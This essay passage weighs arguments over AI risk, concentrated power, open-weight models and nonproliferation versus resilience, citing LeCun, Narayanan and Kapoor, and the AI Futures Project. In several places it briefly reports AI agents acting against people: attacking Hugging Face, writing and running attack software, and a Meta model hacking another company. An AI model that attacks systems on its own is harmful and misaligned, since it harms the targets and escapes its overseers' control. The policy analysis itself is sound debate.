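For dangers of that sort, a government has to change what people gain from their choices, or who shares in the result. Davidson suggests giving everyone some money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on the government choosing to pay them each year, though the government would still have to protect their investments. *How to Count AIs* considers tax credits and a universal basic income, and leaves other kinds of disempowerment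 to politics on the grounds that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But part of the worry about gradual disempowerment is that votes will stop mattering. Rose Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, said it is unclear whether checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI. Butterick is more hopeful about the present. He thinks AI companies still need the public more than the public needs them, which is a reason to change the rules soon.

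Restraining people and changing incentives can conflict. Davidson notes that concentrated power makes coordination easier, because fewer people have to agree. It also makes it easier for those people to rule everyone else. Duvenaud thinks the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, but he also finds that frightening, because mistakes could become permanent. A skeptic who has ruled out misaligned AI has less reason to accept concentrated power for the sake of coordination, and more reason to want control of AI spread widely, as LeCun and Sacks do. But competition would still push firms to replace workers.

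## How does the claim that current AI is not dangerous change its meaning, and what policies rest on it?

People who want control of AI spread widely have to explain why that would be safe, and part of their answer is often that current AI isn't dangerous. This claim can mean at least three things: that today's AI systems won't act against people on their own, that they are too weak to matter much, or that the way people use them does society no great harm.

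Evidence against one of these claims may be irrelevant to another. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents casts doubt on the claim that AI won't act against people, but the attack had nothing to do with inequality. Australia's Robodebt software was neither rebellious nor powerful, yet officials did great harm with it.

If AI is weak, that gives some support to the other two claims, that it won't act against people on its own and that its use is harmless. A system that can't plan is unlikely to get far if it acts against people, and one that can't do most jobs won't replace most workers. But even if AI never acts against people on its own, that gives almost no reason to think its use is harmless, since an obedient system will do whatever harm its owner wants.

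### From "it won't turn on us" to "it does no harm"

Few well-known skeptics argue that AI is harmless because it is obedient, but some make part of that argument. In his August 2025 post, Sacks argued that models don't set their own objectives and need a lot of prompting and checking, then called predictions of mass job loss overhyped. The need for checking is a fair reason to expect fewer job losses, but the lack of objectives isn't, because an employer who replaces a translator with a language model supplies the objective.

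Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three *AI 2027* authors in November 2025, takes a similar step. All five expect AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until then, they say, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. Their example is AI research, where automating one part of the process leaves people to work on whatever is holding up the rest. That is plausible for a researcher, but whether the translator can switch depends on whether anyone will pay for the other tasks, and so on the labour market as much as on AI.

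In his 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw transcribed, LeCun uses "dangerous" in two ways. He objects to people who call AI "intrinsically dangerous", but the dangers he says they cite, hackers and recipes for biological weapons, come from AI's users. He dismisses these as overstated, with little evidence, and then calls restrictions on access "extremely dangerous for democracy", a danger that also comes from people. If AI counts as safe whenever only people can make it harmful, the closed AI he fears also counts as safe.

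Sometimes the audience changes the meaning. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a forum post, describes how journalists, and even other scientists, tend to drop the caveats on a scientific claim when they repeat it. If a researcher says that language models won't develop a wish to dominate, readers may remember only the claim that AI is safe. The post suggests that some speakers may want this, because they benefit from the stronger claim without having to make it.

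The meaning of "safe" has also broadened. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the word has come to cover things such as effects on mental wellbeing, and they think this change has both benefits and costs for policy. One cost may be that when an engineer calls a model safe because it passed tests for dangerous behaviour, the public takes the claim to cover much more than those tests.

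### Keeping the meanings apart

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that new capabilities might be raising the chance of a rogue AI, but did not think this made it a global priority. They argued that AI was already doing harm, would certainly worsen inequality, and would undermine freedom in the hands of "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations". Their doubt about rogue AI led them to give these other dangers more weight.

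They also argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could cause any harm that a rogue AI might, and probably much earlier. This argument is convincing for surveillance and fraud, which plenty of people want to carry out, but less so for extinction, because, as Krueger observed, almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, is just as careful. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that it takes both short-term and long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. They never claim that present systems are harmless, and they say that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance".

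Much of Loi and colleagues' complaint is about calculations of expected lives saved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10^15 people might live in the future and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The project saves a million lives on average, so it seems better than one certain to save 100,000 people now. They object that the one in a billion is only a guess, and that rights such as dignity don't fit into the calculation. They also describe a path to catastrophe that such calculations tend to omit, in which human rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer coordinate against an existential threat.

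This is a good objection to anyone who relies on astronomical numbers of future people, but it has little force against someone who thinks AI could kill most people now alive within ten years. That person doesn't need to count future generations to argue that the danger is urgent.

### The distraction charge

Loi and colleagues also believe that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from harms that are happening now. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the same argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They argued that a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely to kill everyone, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs and so would have reason to keep them alive. They added that people would notice in time if somebody were automating the whole economy. They also argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that making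 extinction a priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation, the military misuse of AI and its effects on workers.

The strongest charge is that companies do this on purpose. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while politicians were discussing laws against discrimination and deepfakes, and that none of those executives then stopped developing them. This may have been a tactic, but someone worried about structural risk would expect sincere executives to do the same, since any who stopped alone would fall behind their competitors.

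Loi and colleagues add that fear of superintelligence suits companies because it doesn't threaten current profits. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training its latest models because of what its agents had done, which must have cost it money.

In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no reliable sign that alarming headlines about extinction make readers care less about immediate harms. But a parliament's time is more limited than a reader's capacity for worry, so warnings about extinction could still distract governments from those harms. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of the assumptions behind rogue-AI scenarios, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) also want regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how societies use AI.

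The charge is most persuasive when applied to the design of laws. Richards and colleagues argue that a limit on releasing open models makes sense if the aim is to keep an autonomous AI from spreading, but could make it harder to inspect AI systems or break up a monopoly. The limit could have these effects even if nobody were distracted.

### When agent risk turns into structural risk

A person who fears AI agents can make the opposite move. Suppose she proposes letting only licensed companies train the largest models, because a badly trained one might escape. A critic replies that language models are too unreliable to take over anything. She answers that AI could still put millions of people out of work and make a few companies enormously powerful, and she keeps supporting the licence. Her answer may be true, but the licence would not help people who lose their jobs, and it could make those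 few companies more powerful by keeping competitors out.

Clear published cases of this are hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of something similar in *AI as Normal Technology*, that people have cited chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attacks to justify limiting who can have powerful AI. But such limits can be a reasonable response to attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* openly proposes restricting chips and model weights to keep them from rogue actors such as terrorists. It recommends a separate measure against loss of control, closely monitoring automated AI research.

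According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues in its July 2026 plan that slowing down would help with several problems at once, including loss of control, concentrated power and mass unemployment. Daniel Kokotajlo reasons that a delay gives society more time to solve all of them. This is partly right, but time helps with concentrated power only if somebody uses it to spread power, and a treaty strong enough to slow every developer would give the governments enforcing it a great deal of control.

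The group seems to have seen the problem. Rodriguez and Cox report that its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, combines a verified agreement between the United States and China with a decade of "spreading the technology's power widely". The group is therefore proposing a specific response to structural harm, not just mentioning it to defend an old policy. But states that had just taken control of AI might not then share it.

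### Name the actor, the capability, the harm and the remedy

Anyone who hears that AI is or isn't dangerous can guard against both shifts by asking who would do the harm, what the AI would have to be able to do, what the harm would be, and what would prevent it.

| Actor | Capability | Harm | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that escapes its developer | Plan and act for long periods without help | Loss of human control | Isolation, monitoring, a halt to training |
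| A terrorist | Explain how to make a pathogen and fix mistakes | Mass death | Screening of DNA orders, limits on access |
| The owners of a few AI assistants | Answer questions well enough that people stop looking elsewhere | A few firms decide what people learn | Competition, open models |
| Thousands of employers, none of them malicious | Do routine work cheaply | Lost wages and bargaining power | Taxes, shared ownership of capital |

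Sacks's claim that models don't set their own objectives belongs in the first row of this table, but his conclusion about jobs belongs in the last. The supporter of the licence made the opposite move and kept her old remedy. People can worry about several rows at once, but they need a reason for each and need to check whether the remedy for one makes another worse.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

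Many skeptics argue that if AI agents aren't dangerous, restricting models only concentrates power. That doesn't follow, because a government might also restrict a model to keep it from terrorists or hackers. LeCun responds that the danger of misuse is overstated. Narayanan and Kapoor take a much stronger position, accepting that the danger is real but arguing that restriction is a poor defence against it.

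Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. They recommend resilience instead, and acknowledge that the two approaches conflict. Governments trying to contain a superintelligence would want few developers and central control, whereas governments trying to contain people who use AI for their own ends would want to prevent the concentration of power, which often means making AI more widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work.

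Part of their programme avoids this conflict. Protecting a free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early-warning systems and shielding whistleblowers should help whatever AI becomes. But they admit that other resilience policies, such as promoting open models and having several regulators instead of one, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be hard with open models, because a government that forbids further releases still can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

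Their case against nonproliferation is partly practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need ever harsher surveillance to enforce its limits. If everyone depends on a few models, a single flaw exposes everyone, as when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. If the weights of a restricted model leak, a society that relied on restriction has little else to protect it. Central control can also make AI systems more powerful. For example, a developer might give a chatbot access to a user's search history to help it detect malicious requests.

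They also argue from principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument is serious but not decisive, because someone who believes an open model will help terrorists can also reasonably object when a company exposes everyone to that risk.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan updated their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted their view on jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products. They explain that their argument about slow adoption was never meant to cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. For misuse, their case depends on whether a new capability helps defence more than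 offence, and on how well society prepares.

They argue that AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and that open-weight models are at most months behind the best closed ones. If restriction delays access by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for everyone having the capability. Security experts should use AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do, and companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen their orders better. The software industry has already faced something similar, since automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders got the same tools as attackers.

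They concede that restricting access might help in the short run and that the transition won't be smooth. They also concede that governments have invested very little in resilience, because it requires many agencies to work together, while an order to a few AI companies needs only one signature. This weakens their case somewhat. Good resilience is probably better than nonproliferation, but a hospital that nobody has helped to secure might be better off with a few months' delay.

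### The case for open models in 2026

At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, LeCun attacked an American ban on distributing Anthropic's most advanced models, according to TechCentral.ie. He called the ban a tool of power and compared it to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. He had made the same comparison at the UN, where he called limits on access "medieval obscurantism".

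A printing press spreads knowledge that people must then act on, whereas an AI agent can act on it for them, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Comparing AI to a printing press therefore suits the language models LeCun describes, which mostly store and repeat what people have written, but it is a poor fit for agents that write and run their own attack software.

LeCun also expected the ban to have little effect, and noted that many new Chinese models are open-weight. This creates a difficulty for him and for Narayanan and Kapoor. If rivals catch up within months, restriction gives little protection, but it also gives the restricted companies little lasting power. If rivals can't catch up, restriction concentrates power but may also protect people. The skeptics could reply that restriction might concentrate power without protecting people, since small law-abiding developers would obey it and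 criminals wouldn't. That seems possible, but it is a narrower claim than saying that restriction is both futile and a grave danger to democracy.

LeCun hopes that Project Tapestry will help countries that can't afford to build a leading model alone. Each partner would train on its own books, recordings and archives without handing them over. Partners would exchange only parameters, the numbers a model learns from its data, and combine them into one model that anyone could adapt. This is a form of federated learning, which LeCun also recommended in an interview with the CFA Institute (2026). Participants from countries including India, Vietnam and Kazakhstan attended a workshop for the project in Paris in May 2026.

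Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, reaches a similar conclusion without playing down AI's dangers. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make. He also argues that outside researchers make AI safer by finding mistakes, much as open criticism did for medicine and aviation.

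Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doesn't share the skeptics' doubts about AI's future. In a 6,500-word essay in August 2026, he wrote that he wanted humanity to keep control of superintelligence "so it serves rather than endangers us". Yet Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that he told an interviewer he worried more about centralization than about any specific risk others were discussing. He promised everyone free or affordable access to Meta's AI and announced the release of an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be careful* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a year earlier he had said Meta needed to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing risks from superintelligence.

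Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. So he could hardly rest his case on AI never acting against people. He also wrote that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, treat a few months as too little to justify a costly system of control. If a month matters that much in a race between countries, it might also matter to a power company that needs to fix its software before attackers get a new tool.

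The case for open models therefore doesn't depend on paradigm skepticism. In another example, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI deeply wrong but suggests that their policies may be right, because it is even more important not to slow down defenders when the technology is powerful.

### What open weights don't distribute

A model's weights are only part of what makes an AI company powerful. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, roughly thirty times the memory of a good laptop with 32 gigabytes. Even if anyone can download the file, most people who want to use it will have to rent computers from someone else.

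Anyone who rents cloud computing will probably rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Ali, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, says in the talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that these companies hold roughly two-thirds of the market. They can give the AI developers they back better access to computing power. Ali suggests rules that governments have used before, such as forbidding a company to discriminate between customers or making it separate its businesses. When railways controlled 90 percent of coal transport, American states and Congress regulated their prices. Governments can adopt all of these measures without deciding whether AI agents are dangerous.

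Open models also cost money to make. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi agrees that a variety of models could reduce concentrated power, and that open models help privacy because they can more easily run on people's own devices. But he thinks commercial interests drive much of the debate and hide the question of money. Ordinary open-source software depends largely on contributed labour, but volunteers can't contribute a data centre. An open model therefore usually depends on a rich company or government that is willing to give it away and can stop doing so.

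Konwinski anticipates this. He says a new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars to train, so he proposes a research commons with its own computing power and staff, funded by public and philanthropic money. He admits that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but he hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

Customers may be the hardest thing to share. Zuckerberg's plan would make Meta's assistant available to everyone and auction computing power to paying users. Many people would be able to use AI, but Meta would still own the data centres and decide how the assistant behaves, and people with more money could buy more computing power. He has promised a private mode in which Meta can't see conversations, and an independent board with power over release standards. These promises matter because LeCun warned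 at the UN about almost exactly this situation, in which one company offers an assistant to billions of people.

Still, open weights let a university study a model it has downloaded, and let a ministry keep using one if the supplier cuts off access or changes its terms. Open weights protect people better against losing access than against a company that owns most of the computers.

### Setting "speculative" risks aside

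The AI Futures Project accepts parts of the skeptics' argument but not their ranking of dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss. They use "speculative" for a risk that might turn out to have been zero all along. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and more observations could settle which. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a 10 percent chance of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more research won't bring it near 0 or 100.

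In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group disputes the distinction. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. An unknown fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could settle much of that disagreement, just as facts about future AI could settle the disagreement about AI. The group grants that AI is the harder case but considers this a difference of degree.

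It also argues that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the distinction were sound. In early March 2020, some people expected the new coronavirus to become a pandemic because cases were growing exponentially. Others said this forecast required unproven assumptions, and that most alarming predictions fail. The group thinks governments should have acted on their best guess. It acknowledges that many scares come to nothing, but says that great uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if one were sure of safety.

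The asteroid supports this last point, since nobody thought a 2 percent chance of impact was a reason to stop watching it. But Narayanan and Kapoor want more research to settle the question of misalignment, and policies that help either way. The AI Futures Project admits that it is inferring a recommendation to ignore misalignment, which the pair never explicitly made. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor said that the AI Futures Project's response "mostly talks past us" and declined to answer it point by point.

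The group agrees that control without alignment might work indefinitely if AI stays unintelligent and doesn't act like an agent, so here it differs from paradigm skeptics mainly about where AI is going. It also argues that average adoption matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armies, which it thinks will move fast. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The group uses this argument to explain how AI could speed up its own development. The argument also matters for structural danger, because the power gap between institutions could widen if the most powerful adopt AI quickly while those that should restrain them adopt it slowly.

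### What both sides accept

The joint statement of November 2025 grew out of a workshop that July, where some participants tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote the first draft. In the final version, the two sides agree on eleven points, though their long-term expectations differ enormously. The three *AI 2027* authors give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

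Both sides expect AI to be at least as important as the internet. They agree that most existing benchmarks could soon become too easy for AI, but that it might still fail in 2029 at a task as simple as booking a flight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI in the next decade would not be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* that nobody has solved alignment and that, on the present course, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't catch. Both sides want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep current AI from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. So Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can control current AI if they take precautions, not that it would never act against people. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems.

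Both sides also want independent audits, published safety measures, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They want AI to spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible. And they think governments should watch for companies that secretly use AI to improve their own AI rapidly.

None of the eleven points deals with open-weight models or with people using AI to concentrate power, though both sides have written about concentrated power elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the dangers of normal technology, and in one ending of *AI 2027* a few people gain irreversible control. Some of the agreed measures would still help. An auditor or whistleblower who exposed a secret programme of rapid self-improvement would warn the public about both a possible loss of control and a company that might soon be too powerful to restrain.
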